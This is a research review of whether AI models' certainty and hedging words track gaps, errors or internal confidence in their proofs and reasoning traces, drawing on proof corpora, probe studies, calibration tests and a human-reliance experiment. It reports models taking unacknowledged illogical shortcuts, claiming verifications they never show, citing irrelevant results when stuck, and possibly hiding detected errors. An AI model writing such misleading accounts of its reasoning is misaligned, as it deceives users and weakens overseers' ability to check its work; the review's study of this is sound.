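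AI models fairly often reach right answers without valid proofs. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,062 proofs that six models wrote for 1,010 competition problems. Thirteen judges graded the proofs, all of whom had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection for it. On problems with a definite final answer, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 were about equally accurate. When the judges also required a valid proof, Gemini's score fell by 8 per cent and o3's by almost 30 per cent. A correct proof accompanied 59.5 per cent of o3's answers. Some failed proofs will have contained false steps rather than true but unverified ones, and the scores do not separate the two.

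The models rarely acknowledged gaps in their proofs, even though their instructions described expressing uncertainty about a step as much better than making a false claim. More than 1,700 incorrect solutions contained only 114 statements that the model could not solve the problem, and all but five came from o3. A proof with no admission of doubt could therefore still have a large gap.

*Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026) checks AI proofs for such holes before comparing their style, for instance how concise they are. It does so because models that fail to solve a problem often produce elegant-looking but incorrect proofs. A language model first checks that the final answer is right, then that each step follows from the problem statement, an earlier step or a standard mathematical fact. The second check removes incomplete solutions and lucky guesses. On 200 sampled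 solutions, this filter was 93.5 per cent accurate when compared with a stronger model's judgements, after people had resolved the disagreements.

The second check is close to a test for unverified steps, but the filter gives only one result for the whole solution. If Petrov and colleagues had recorded a result for every step, anyone could have counted how many failing steps contained "clearly".

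### Illogical shortcuts in competition problems

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) came closest to a step-level study in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, but they looked for a more serious fault, which they call unfaithful illogical shortcuts. These are steps in which a model uses plainly invalid reasoning to reach its answer and never acknowledges it.

The researchers used problems from the Putnam, a very difficult mathematics competition for undergraduates, and kept the 215 whose answers are hard to guess. They discarded wrong answers to avoid counting ordinary mistakes as shortcuts. A language model then picked out the steps that the stated argument depended on. For each step, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether the final answer relied on the step and whether the solution later replaced it with another approach. If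 all eight answers fitted the pattern of a shortcut, a researcher read the response to confirm that it contained one.

| Model | Right answers with a shortcut | Shortcut steps among those examined |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13 of 69 (18.8%) | 21 of 1,261 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 5 of 114 (4.4%) | 10 of 3,726 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 3 of 81 (3.7%) | 4 of 944 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 2 of 172 (1.2%) | 3 of 1,411 |

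Claude with extended thinking and DeepSeek R1, which both reason at length before answering, took fewer shortcuts than their counterparts. Arcuschin and colleagues also tested two Qwen models, but the published shortcut rate for each appears to use the other model's number of correct answers as the denominator.

These rates are a lower bound on gaps of all kinds, because the judge's instructions were not to penalise steps that an expert could follow, so it would have passed many true but unargued claims. A newer judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, flagged 24 of Claude's 69 right answers, but nobody seems to have reviewed those flags by hand in the same way.

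Leaving out wrong answers also hid many shortcuts. The researchers ran Claude, without extended thinking, twice more on each of the 13 problems where it had taken a shortcut. Of the 26 new responses, 17 contained a shortcut, and only five of those reached the right answer. Eight of the nine without a shortcut were right. All the responses were to the same 13 problems, so differences in difficulty probably don't fully explain the contrast, though the numbers are small.

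Even for Claude without extended thinking, only 1.7 per cent of the steps were shortcuts. If "clearly" doubled that risk, a reader would still have to check about 30 marked steps to find one shortcut. Having Claude assess the steps of its own solutions in a separate conversation worked better. It flagged 105 of the 1,261 steps as illogical, including 17 of the 21 confirmed shortcuts. About 16 per cent of the flagged steps were therefore shortcuts, nearly ten times the base rate. This comparison probably favours Claude, because the original judge was the same model with extended thinking. Still, a search for certainty words would have to do about as well to have any advantage beyond being easy to run.

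### How the quoted gaps are worded

Arcuschin and colleagues print excerpts from four responses with shortcuts, and none of the excerpts contains "clearly", "obviously" or "trivially". In one, Claude adds up the infinite series 2 + 4 + 8 + … and gets −2, because it applies a formula that works only when the terms shrink. It introduces this step by simply stating that these are geometric series. In another, Claude writes "The key insight is" before an invalid inference about a matrix (a table of numbers). It correctly says that a certain quantity must be a perfect square, but concludes from this that the quantity is not zero, even though zero is a perfect square.

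In the other two excerpts, Claude claims to have made checks that it does not show. One problem is to find the positive whole numbers n for which 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers a, b and c. Claude finds a solution for n = 1. For n = 2 it tries a = 1, b = 2 and c = 2, which gives 14 on the left and 16 on the right. It then writes "After careful examination of the constraints" and says there are no solutions for any n of 2 or more.

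That conclusion is true, and so is the final answer, n = 1, but most readers could not supply the missing argument at a glance. When n is 3 or more, a, b and c must all be even, so halving them gives a smaller solution, and positive whole numbers cannot be halved for ever. When n is 2, this argument fails, and the proof has to use divisibility by 3 instead. Claude gives neither argument.

In the fourth excerpt, the model Qwen 72B has to find a whole number with a certain property. It proposes 2, makes a false statement about the calculation it would need to do, and writes "After testing and verifying, we find that a=2 satisfies the condition." The response contains no such test. Someone relying on word counts could easily mistake this for good practice. Pandey and colleagues' score, for instance, treats words such as "check" as signs that a model has addressed its uncertainty.

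Dekoninck and colleagues give two similar examples. Asked to prove a result about every acute-angled triangle, Grok 3 Mini described calculations for particular triangles, wrote that they "confirm" the result, and attributed the numerical discrepancies to rounding. "Confirm" expresses a stronger commitment to the claim, but it isn't one of the words Dennett or the mathematicians warn about. In more than 15 solutions, Gemini 2.5 Pro cited a geometry problem from the 2004 Olympiad shortlist, often when the problem it was solving had nothing to do with geometry. It tended to do this where it appeared to be stuck.

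Researchers chose all these excerpts to illustrate particular faults, and the full responses may contain certainty words elsewhere, so the excerpts cannot show how often gaps come with a "clearly". But they suggest that an overseer who searches for suspicious phrases should include claims of unseen checks ("after careful examination", "we can verify that") and appeals to sources that the argument doesn't need. A claimed check is easier to follow up than a "clearly", because the reader can look for the check.

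### Graders who already distrust "trivial"

People who grade AI proofs often assume that these words mark gaps. Judges for the Open Proof Corpus had to mark a proof incorrect if it described a step as trivial when it was not immediately obvious. The models had been told not to skip steps, and the judges were to assume that a model that called such a step trivial could not derive it. But a proof that skipped an easy step lost only about one point out of seven and could still count as correct.

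Some automated graders now use versions of this policy. *BrokenMath* (2025), a benchmark that tests whether models go along with users in theorem proving, has a grading prompt with almost the same rule about trivial steps. *QED-Nano* (2026), a project to train a small model to prove hard theorems, uses a grading prompt that includes a warning that language models "often bluff" and an instruction to lower the score for any skipped step or vague statement.

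This is a sensible grading policy because it makes the writer responsible for showing the argument. But it makes the grades unreliable as evidence of what the word indicates about the model's reasoning. If judges reject proofs for saying "trivially", the word will predict rejection even when the model could have derived every step it described that way.

After the first several hundred proofs, judges in the Open Proof Corpus also saw an automatic summary of each proof with up to four possible problems. The model that wrote the summaries had instructions to highlight every step called trivial or obvious, even steps it assessed as truly trivial. Judges who look harder at highlighted steps will find more of the gaps there and miss more elsewhere. Dekoninck and colleagues found no significant change in how often the human verdicts agreed with that model's own verdicts after the summaries appeared.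 This suggests that the summaries did not distort the overall grades, but it does not show whether the judges looked in the same places as before.

One part of the corpus avoids some of these issues. For each of 60 difficult problems, judges graded eight proofs, all from the same model and without the automatic summaries. A researcher could hold difficulty constant by comparing proofs of the same problem that use "clearly" or "trivially" with those that don't. Where the judges highlighted particular sentences, the researcher could also check whether the faulty sentence contained the word. However, the rule about trivial steps would still affect the grades, and the models' instructions may have made them use such words less than usual.

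### A test that could settle it

A better test needs a measure of gaps that does not depend on how the proof is worded or who reads it. Human judgement alone cannot provide one because, as Petrov and colleagues note, an expert may prefer a compressed argument and supply the missing steps, while a novice needs to see them. Formal proofs offer a more uniform standard, since a proof in a language such as Lean must be detailed enough for a computer to check every inference. If an informal proof and a Lean version follow the same argument, the Lean version shows how much reasoning the informal proof left out at each "clearly".

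Researchers could start with problems from PutnamBench, a collection that developers use to test models on formal proofs. Dekoninck and colleagues already have 564 informal proofs of 114 of these problems, but their instructions discouraged words such as "trivially". Researchers studying these words would therefore need new proofs from models given no instructions about skipping steps.

They would then split each proof into steps and delete the certainty words, so that nobody assessing a step knew whether it had contained one. Each step would become a small theorem of its own, with everything the proof had already established as its assumptions. A program would try to prove the theorem, and also to disprove it, within a fixed limit on computing time. Three steps from the examples in this report show the range of possible results:

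| Step in the proof | Small theorem | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "clearly 3 divides n" | If 9 divides n, then 3 divides n | True, with a very short proof |
| "clearly 12 divides n" | If 12 divides n², then 12 divides n | False, for example when n is 6 |
| "After careful examination of the constraints" | 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers for n ≥ 2 | True, but the proof needs two arguments missing from the text |

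The fairest test would compare steps marked "clearly" with other steps that the model asserts without argument. Comparing them with all other steps would mostly show that writers use "clearly" when they don't plan to explain. If the marked assertions were false less often than the unmarked ones, that would suggest the model reports its confidence honestly. If they were false more often or needed longer proofs, the model would be using "clearly" to cover gaps, or copying people who do.

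The researchers could then ask the model several times to write out the missing argument for each assertion. This would separate steps the model could have justified from steps it could not. A long Lean proof shows only that the text left out a lot of work, which the model may have been able to do.

All the proofs would need to be of the same kind, because the phrasing of a request also affects how often models use certainty words. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) gave four models 2,939 personal dilemmas from an online forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. They scored each explanation by counting words such as "clearly", "obviously", "definitely" and "certainly", subtracting hedges such as "perhaps" and "seems", and dividing by length. Retelling a dilemma in the third person made the explanations sound more certain,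 though the underlying conflict was the same. The retelling also changed 27.3 per cent of the verdicts, compared with 7.5 per cent after trivial edits. No other change to the dilemmas themselves altered as many verdicts or made the models sound as sure. Removing the instructions on how to judge the dilemmas altered more verdicts, about 55 per cent.

The change in wording was small, about one word in 1,200. Because the score subtracts hedges, the change may reflect fewer hedges rather than more certainty words. But even a small effect could skew the results of a study that compared uses of "clearly" in formal proofs and casual explanations.

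The length of a Lean proof is an imperfect measure too. Some facts that anyone can see from a diagram need long formal proofs, and a step may take many lines only because Lean's library lacks a standard result. The researchers would be safer comparing steps within one area of mathematics and counting the new ideas a proof needs as well as its lines. If the program can neither prove nor disprove a step in the time allowed, they would have to record it as undecided rather than as a gap. They would also need a person to check that each small theorem means the same as the original step, since a mistranslation could make a sound step look false.

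Even a clear result would apply only to mathematics. No program can reconstruct the reasoning that "clearly" replaces in a legal memo or a medical explanation, so people would have to judge whether the evidence supports the claim, though the certainty words could still be hidden from them. Code would be easier to check. When a model says that a function obviously handles an empty list, a researcher can run the function on an empty list.

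## Do the words match the model's internal confidence?

In the models researchers have tested, wording matches internal confidence only loosely. Models tend to sound less sure where their next-token probabilities are more spread out, but their wording has little connection with other measures of internal confidence. Training a model to reason at length can make it sound much less sure while its measured confidence stays about the same or rises.

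This counts against the hypothesis that confidence words simply reflect the model's internal confidence. Even if they did, they wouldn't show that a step is correct, because a model can assign high confidence to a false step.

### Scoring the match step by step

Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, gave each step of a reasoning trace two scores between 0 and 1. One of them, decisiveness (D), measures how sure the step sounds. Gemini 2.5 Flash, another language model, rated decisiveness after seeing some scored examples. "Joris Delle was probably born in Épinal, France" scored 0.689, and "The answer is 100" scored 1.0. Gemini's ratings correlated with people's ratings at 0.88 for short hedged statements and 0.63 for longer passages.

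The other score, C, is the model's internal confidence in the step. Nobody can observe this directly, so the researchers estimated it in three ways.

DeepConf measures how sharply the next-token probabilities peak. At each token, it averages the logarithms of the five highest probabilities and reverses the sign. If one token has a probability of 99 per cent and four others have 0.25 per cent each, the result is 4.8. If all five have 20 per cent, it is 1.6. The researchers divide the result by 8 and cap it at 1, which gives 0.60 and 0.20 in these examples. They then average these values over the tokens in the step.

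Recurrent Confidence Chain (RCC) uses the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote. It links each step to the one before it using the model's hidden states, the numbers inside the network. It then takes a weighted average of the step's own score (40%) and the running score for the trace so far (60%). If the running score is 0.9 and a new step's own score is 0.4, RCC gives the step 0.70.

The sampling estimate needs no access to the model's internals. The researchers give the model the question and all the earlier steps, and have it continue ten times. If a judge model finds that four of the ten continuations are consistent with the original step, C is 0.4.

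The faithfulness of a step is

F = 1 − |D − C|.

Suppose a step sounds 0.9 sure (D = 0.9) but the model's internal confidence is 0.4 (C = 0.4). Its faithfulness is F = 1 − |0.9 − 0.4| = 0.5. If the model had hedged enough to bring D down to 0.4, F would have been 1. A step with D = 0.4 and C = 0.9 also scores 0.5, so you can't tell from F whether the wording overstates or understates the model's confidence.

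The scale for D also has a maximum of 1.0. The plain statement "The answer is 100" already gets that score, so adding "clearly" could not raise it. The results are therefore much better evidence about hedges and hesitation than about certainty words.

### How uninformative words can score well

Imagine two models whose internal confidence varies from step to step in the same way. Model A's wording always expresses a confidence of 0.8, while Model B's wording always expresses 0.3 less than its internal confidence.

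| Internal confidence | A's decisiveness | A's faithfulness | B's decisiveness | B's faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Average | 0.8 | 0.88 | 0.5 | 0.70 |

A scores higher, but its wording doesn't show which steps have lower internal confidence. B's wording ranks all five steps correctly by confidence.

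Gani and colleagues recognise that a uniformly decisive model can score well. For their main results, they give equal weight to each part of the model's observed confidence range, so that a large cluster of confident traces cannot dominate the score. This helps, but not when the range is narrow. If confidence ran only from 0.6 to 1.0, a model that always sounded 0.8 sure would still score about 0.90. Even if it ran from 0 to 1, a model that always sounded 0.5 sure would score 0.75. The two main reasoning models in the study, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, scored between about 0.65 and 0.79.

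Correlations are more useful here because a model that always used the same tone would not produce one. The researchers ranked steps by decisiveness and by internal confidence, then compared the two rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings, and 0 would mean no relationship. The average correlation was 0.445 with DeepConf, 0.210 with RCC and 0.163 with sampling.

The DeepConf figure may overstate how well the models' words match their confidence. Devic and colleagues found that words such as "maybe" and "wait" tend to appear where the next token is hard to predict. Such a word could therefore lower both D and C for a step, even if the model were just as confident in the claim itself. RCC has the opposite problem, because 60 per cent of each score comes from earlier steps and a sudden doubt is only partly reflected in it.

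Sampling measures how reliably the model would take the same step again, not how likely the step is to be right. In one test story, Emily moves a logbook from an aircraft's passenger cabin to the cockpit dashboard, and the question is where Charles would look for it. QwQ wrongly chose the dashboard after three steps, with a sampling confidence of 1.0. The DeepSeek model took 147 steps to reach the right answer, the passenger cabin, with a sampling confidence of 0.54.

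The wording understated the model's internal confidence more often than it overstated it when confidence was measured by RCC (65 against 27 per cent of examples) or DeepConf (54 against 31 per cent). When confidence was measured by sampling, understatement and overstatement were almost equally common. But these comparisons depend on how the confidence scores are scaled. If the researchers had divided the DeepConf scores by 10 instead of 8, more of the wording would have seemed overconfident, though the ranking of the steps would hardly have changed.

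### Reasoning training changes the tone

Gani and colleagues also compared two ordinary chat models with versions that other researchers had trained to reason at length. The training material was a large collection of mathematics and science traces written by DeepSeek-R1. These are the results on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions:

| Model | Decisiveness | DeepConf confidence | RCC confidence |
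|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 0.804 | 0.739 | 0.841 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reasoning version | 0.463 | 0.787 | 0.888 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, original | 0.959 | 0.909 | 0.911 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, reasoning version | 0.584 | 0.822 | 0.925 |

Llama sounded much less sure after the training, but both estimates of its internal confidence rose. Qwen's tone changed by a similar amount, but its DeepConf confidence fell less than a quarter as much as its decisiveness. The changes in tone were smaller on competition mathematics, where Llama's decisiveness fell from 0.79 to 0.63.

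The most likely explanation is that the model copied the style of DeepSeek-R1's traces. They contain a lot of hesitation and self-correction, and a model trained to imitate them will pick up those habits whatever its internal confidence. Part of the fall in decisiveness may come from the way Gemini rated the steps. One of its scored examples is a pair of questions with a decisiveness of 0.011, so a step such as "Does 12 really divide n?" would lower the average even if the model went on to answer confidently.

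Other training has had the opposite effect. A version of Qwen3-8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces sounded more sure than the standard version but had lower DeepConf confidence, which brought its wording and confidence closer together. The same amount of hesitation can therefore mean different things in different models, so an overseer should compare a hesitant trace with others from the same model. Telling the models to express their confidence accurately hardly changed the average faithfulness scores.

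### What a probe detects and a word count misses

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's hidden states to predict something, such as whether the model's answer is wrong. If a probe does much better than a person reading the model's text, the hidden states must contain information that the reader did not find in the text.

In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on 100 mathematics problems, mainly using the small model Qwen2.5-3B. On 200 other problems, the probe predicted wrong answers from the end of the trace with an AUROC of 0.95. From the end of the first step, it reached 0.79, while a classifier using that step's words reached 0.59. When asked to rate its confidence, the model averaged 4.55 out of 5 for wrong traces and 4.87 for right ones. Yuan and colleagues conclude that models detect their own errors and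 conceal them.

The evidence for concealment is weaker than these figures suggest. The first-step result comes from 89 traces, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.63 to 0.84. The comparison with the text was also uneven, because the hidden state after the first step reflects both the question and the step, while the text classifier was given only the step's word frequencies. A capable reader who also had the question might have closed some of the gap. Hedges could not have helped, because at most 1 per cent of the traces contained any.

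The model's stated confidence was also of some use, since it tended to be slightly lower when the model was wrong. The two averages are close, but stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.67 on the 200 problems.

Difficulty is a bigger problem, as it was for hedges, because a probe can predict many errors from the question's difficulty alone, without detecting anything wrong in the reasoning. To control for this, the researchers had each model attempt 50 problems five times, and compared right and wrong traces for the same problem. They measured the difference with Cohen's d, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of the scores.

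| Model | Problems with both right and wrong traces | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 18 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 18 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24 | 0.69 |

If the scores follow bell curves, a d of 0.55 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.65, and a d of 0.13 to about 0.54. Both are far below 0.95, so much of the probe's success probably came from separating hard problems from easy ones. The paper's text gives a range of 0.55 to 0.83 for these effects, which omits the 0.13 result. For a reasoning model based on DeepSeek-R1, the difference was in the wrong direction (d = −0.30), though with 14 problems this could easily be chance.

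Three of the four models still show a moderate difference on the same problem, which suggests that their hidden states contain some information about the particular trace.

The model may not be able to use that information. Yuan and colleagues generated twelve traces per problem and picked the one that the probe rated least likely to be wrong. For the 3B model, this gave the right answer 62 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for a random choice and 75 per cent for the most common answer. At least one of the twelve was right on 88 per cent of problems. A probe that mainly detects hard problems would do badly at this task, since all twelve traces answer the same problem.

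Attempts to use the model's internal error signal to improve accuracy also failed. Removing the "error" pattern from the hidden states raised accuracy by at most four percentage points. Blending in hidden states from correct traces ruined the output at higher strengths, and the 3B model's accuracy fell to zero. The methods were crude, so these failures do not prove that no model could use the signal. But "conceal" implies that the model could have reported the error and did not, and finding a signal in the hidden states does not show that the model could report it.

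### Planted errors

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, partly controlled for problem difficulty by inserting the errors themselves. They wrote arithmetic problems that took two to four steps and replaced one of the model's earlier answers with a wrong one, such as a number ten times too large. They could then compare the same problem with and without the error.

A probe detected the planted error with an AUROC above 0.98 in all five set-ups (four small models, plus a reasoning mode of one of them). It still scored above 0.91 on types of error not seen in training. But it did no better than guessing (0.47 to 0.53) at predicting which planted errors would spoil the final answer.

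This is compatible with the findings of Yuan and colleagues, who trained their probe to predict wrong answers. Goel's probe learned to recognise a bad number in the text so far, and nearly every trace with a planted error contained one that was easy to detect. The outcome then depended on how the model used that number.

The models' wording did not signal their errors. Without the reasoning mode, the models produced no hedges or overconfident phrases in 258 traces each, so searching for "clearly" or "perhaps" would have found nothing. With the reasoning mode on, the model hedged in 1 to 2 per cent of traces. When asked for a confidence score, the models nearly always chose the top or bottom of the scale, and were wrong about equally often at both ends. The absence of hedging after a step is therefore poor evidence that the step was right.

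However, the models solved only 23 to 31 per cent of the unaltered problems without the reasoning mode, so few answers could change from right to wrong, and the finding about spoiled answers rests on few cases. The reasoning mode cut accuracy on the unaltered problems from 29 to 13 per cent, which suggests that the set-up did not suit it. Its traces also contained almost no hedges, unlike the hesitant ones that Gani and colleagues describe.

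### "Wait" before and after the answer settles

Reasoning models often write "wait" or "let's check" when they seem to have finished. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) tested whether the answer was still undecided at such points. They cut each reasoning trace off after every sentence, made the model answer immediately, and recorded how probable its answer was. Typically, one sentence raised confidence much more than any other, and the answer then stayed the same to the end. They call this point the commitment boundary. Depending on the dataset, it came 13 to 23 per cent of the way through Gemma 4 26B's traces and 43 to 68 per cent of the way through gpt-oss-20b's.

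Words such as "wait", "but", "check" and "let's" were about as common among the first three words of sentences after the boundary as before it, and no word's frequency shifted in the same direction in all three models tested. A sentence that opens with "wait" is therefore not evidence that the model might still change its answer.

A "wait" after the boundary could still introduce a real check. Someone who adds up a bill twice and gets the same total has still checked it. The method also makes late checks seem to have no effect, because a "wait" that led to a different final answer would normally fall before the boundary. And the later text had some influence on the answer. When the researchers altered half the numbers after the boundary in gpt-oss-20b's traces on competition problems, 28 per cent of the answers changed.

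*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found backtracking and "aha" moments more informative. It used probes to track which answer the hidden states favoured in two larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On easy questions, the probes could often identify the final answer long before a reader of the trace could. But backtracking and "aha" moments occurred almost exclusively in responses where the probes showed large shifts in which answer the model favoured.

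Both findings can be right, because Boppana and colleagues compared whole responses, while Scalena and colleagues compared places within a trace. A model that struggles with a question may write "wait" while its answer is changing and keep writing it afterwards. The word would then be a sign that the model had trouble somewhere in the trace, but not of where. Boppana and colleagues also looked at whole behaviours such as backtracking, which are better evidence of a change of mind than a sentence that begins with "but".

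### Does "probably" keep its meaning?

A model's confidence words could differ from ordinary usage and still be useful if the model used them consistently. If answers containing "probably" were reliably right 60 per cent of the time, a reader could learn to take the word to mean a 60 per cent chance.

Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, built this kind of dictionary for seven models on seven sets of questions. They asked each model to include a confidence phrase in its answer, then recorded how often the answers with each phrase were right. In their example, GPT-4o used "fairly certain" in 31 answers to one set of questions and got 20 of them right, so the dictionary listed the phrase as 65 per cent. The dictionaries were off by an average of 8 percentage points on new questions from the same set and 18 points on other sets. The ranking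 of phrases by accuracy also changed between sets, with an average rank correlation of only 0.21, so a phrase that went with high accuracy on legal questions might go with low accuracy on medical ones.

Most of this instability tracks how hard the questions are. When a model did better on a set of questions overall, its answers containing any given phrase were usually right more often too. A reader who learns from easy questions how often "probably" answers are right will trust the word too much on hard ones.

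Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, repeated this test with internal confidence instead of accuracy. They tested 13 models on 11 datasets and estimated confidence from how often a model's repeated answers agreed. Again, the phrases' meanings were fairly stable within a dataset and less so across datasets. The ranking of the phrases seemed steadier this time, with correlations of at least 0.68 for eleven of the models, but the researchers had counted the absence of a hedge as one of the phrases. When they removed it, the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, though it did not fall for the small Qwen3-1.7B.

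So for most of these models, whether an answer contains a hedge is more informative than which hedge it contains. This fits Pandey and colleagues' finding that traces with no hedges were unusually accurate. Both dictionary studies used short answers and asked for the phrases, so a "perhaps" that appears unprompted in a long trace may be even harder to interpret.

Liu and colleagues also asked the models for numerical confidence, which was off by an average of 17 points. The dictionary was more accurate than the numbers for six of the seven models within a dataset, but less accurate for six of the seven across datasets. The within-dataset comparison favours words, because the dictionary draws on a record of past answers and the numbers were used as given. A researcher could have used the same record to correct the numbers, for example by treating "90 per cent" from a particular model as 70.

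### Why stated confidence can be well calibrated anyway

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable verdict on reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*. They compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts on six sets of questions, asking each model to place its confidence in one of ten bands, from "Almost no chance (0–0.1)" to "Almost certain (0.9–1.0)". The reasoning model was better calibrated on every measure in 33 of the 36 comparisons. On trivia questions, for example, Qwen2.5-32B and a reasoning version of it both answered about 72 per cent correctly, but the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 13 percentage points for the original and 4 for the reasoning version.

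The researchers then edited the reasoning version's traces and asked for its confidence again. When they cut the alternatives it had considered and its backtracking, the gap grew from 4 to 16 points. When they removed only phrases such as "I think" and "maybe", the gap grew to 11 points, while accuracy stayed the same. So hedges in a trace can affect the confidence a model later reports. Yet without them, the model was better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, with AUROC rising from 0.78 to 0.84. It reported either 95 or 65 per cent nearly every time, and the answers it rated at 95 were mostly right.

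Yoon and colleagues asked models for a considered judgement of their confidence in the final answer and compared it with whether the answer was correct. Gani and colleagues rated the tone of every step and compared it with the model's internal confidence. The contrast is not between numbers and words, since Yoon and colleagues got similar results when they asked for only one or the other. A model can do well on one test and badly on the other. Suppose its wording is hesitant throughout its traces, with an average decisiveness of 0.5, while its internal confidence is 0.9. Its faithfulness is about 0.6, but if it then reports 90 per cent confidence in its final answers and is right 90 per cent of the time, its stated confidence is perfectly calibrated.

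A tone that matches internal confidence less closely can be closer to the model's actual accuracy, because internal confidence is often too high. On SuperGPQA, Gani's DeepSeek model was right 40 per cent of the time, but its average DeepConf confidence was 0.84 and its decisiveness was 0.74. Gani and colleagues do not report accuracy for the reasoning version of Llama. If it was right about 45 per cent of the time, its decisiveness of 0.46 was a much better guide to its overall accuracy than the original model's 0.80 would have been. Readers would still not know which answers to doubt unless the tone also differed between right and wrong answers.

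Yoon and colleagues also mostly used larger models, with 32 billion parameters, whereas Gani's before-and-after comparison used models with 7 and 8 billion. Yoon and colleagues found that the advantage of reasoning models grew with size. Some of their reasoning models rarely assessed their confidence until the researchers inserted a prompt asking for an assessment, so an overseer who reads only ordinary traces may never see one. Even when asked, the reasoning version of Qwen2.5-32B seldom reported confidence below 55 per cent. On a harder set of factual questions, where it was right about half the time, its stated confidence and its accuracy differed by 20 points.

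## Do people check less when the reasoning sounds sure?

People report fewer errors in AI reasoning when it contains words such as "obvious" and "definitely". In the main experiment on this, readers reported an error in 40.5 per cent of confident passages and 50.4 per cent of hedged ones. But the experiment did not measure how carefully they checked. Confident wording may simply make people less willing to complain, even about correct reasoning.

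### An experiment with three tones

In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), Park, Deng and colleagues recruited 800 people in the United States through an online marketplace for small tasks. Each person saw a picture and a short description of an everyday situation, a chain of reasoning about whether someone's behaviour was morally acceptable, and a verdict. The situations came from a dataset that records the majority view of each one, and half the verdicts agreed with that view.

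GPT-4 wrote the original chains, and the researchers read them all and replaced any that had faults. They then planted three kinds of flaw. For an omission, they removed a sentence that the verdict depended on and edited the surrounding text to hide the gap. For a contradiction, they reversed the meaning of such a sentence. For a hallucination, they added a plausible detail that neither the picture nor the description supported.

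GPT-4 also wrote each chain in three tones. The confident tone used words such as "clear", "obvious" and "definitely", and the hedged tone used words such as "might", "perhaps" and "seems". The neutral tone used "likely", "probably" and "suggests", but the first version of the paper also describes neutral as the wording before any tone edits, so it is unclear whether the neutral chains contained those words. If they did, the experiment never compared confident wording with plain statements, which models mostly write.

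Readers reported a factual or logical error in 50.4 per cent of hedged chains of reasoning, 47.0 per cent of neutral ones and 40.5 per cent of confident ones. They also rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with the verdict and how far they would trust the system to make similar judgements without human review.

With one response per person, each tone had about 267 readers, so the difference between any two tones has a margin of error of about eight points. The gap between hedged and confident chains is larger than that, but the gap between neutral and confident chains is not. Park and colleagues' statistical models also adjust for the situation and the kind of flaw, which should narrow the margin a little. The first version of the paper has the same results for each kind of flaw but different results for tone: about 50 per cent for neutral, 49 for hedged and 42 for confident. Confident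 chains scored lowest in both versions, so that finding is firmer than any benefit from hedging.

Tone made almost no difference to agreement or trust. When the verdict matched the majority view, average agreement was 4.97 for confident chains, 5.11 for neutral ones and 5.16 for hedged ones. The first version concludes that confident tones "inflate reliance", but these numbers don't support that. Most people have their own opinion about a moral question, and a few adverbs may not change it much. Average agreement fell to about 2.5 when the verdict went against the majority.

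### Missing steps are the hardest flaw to notice

The kind of flaw mattered much more than the tone. These are the shares of readers who reported an error:

| Reasoning | Verdict matches majority | Verdict goes against majority | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4% | 27% | 15.5% |
| Omission | 31% | 48% | 39.4% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% | 69.0% |
| Hallucination | 51% | 78% | about 65% |

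Readers' yes-or-no answers distinguished chains with contradictions from clean ones with an AUROC of about 0.77, but the AUROC for chains with omissions was only about 0.62. Many readers seem to have judged the reasoning by its conclusion. Readers reported an error in a sound chain with an unpopular verdict almost as often (27 per cent) as in a chain with a missing premise and a popular verdict (31 per cent). Of the readers who were shown an omission with a popular verdict, 42 per cent both missed the omission and rated their agreement or trust at 5 or higher.

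Of the planted flaws, omissions are the closest to unverified steps, since in both cases the text lacks something the argument needs. The confident tone also reduced error reports most for omissions, by up to ten points compared with the neutral tone. However, Park and colleagues acknowledge that some readers may have noticed a missing sentence but not reported it because they thought its content was too obvious to need stating.

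### Worse at spotting errors, or less willing to report them?

The rates for each tone seem to mix flawed chains with clean ones. The first version of the paper describes them as averages over the three kinds of flaw. But for verdicts that matched the majority view, the rates for the three tones average 35 per cent, while those for the three kinds of flaw average 46 per cent. These figures are consistent only if the tone rates include clean chains. Fewer error reports could therefore mean that readers missed more flaws, raised fewer false alarms, or both. Park and colleagues do not report false alarms for each tone, even in the appendix.

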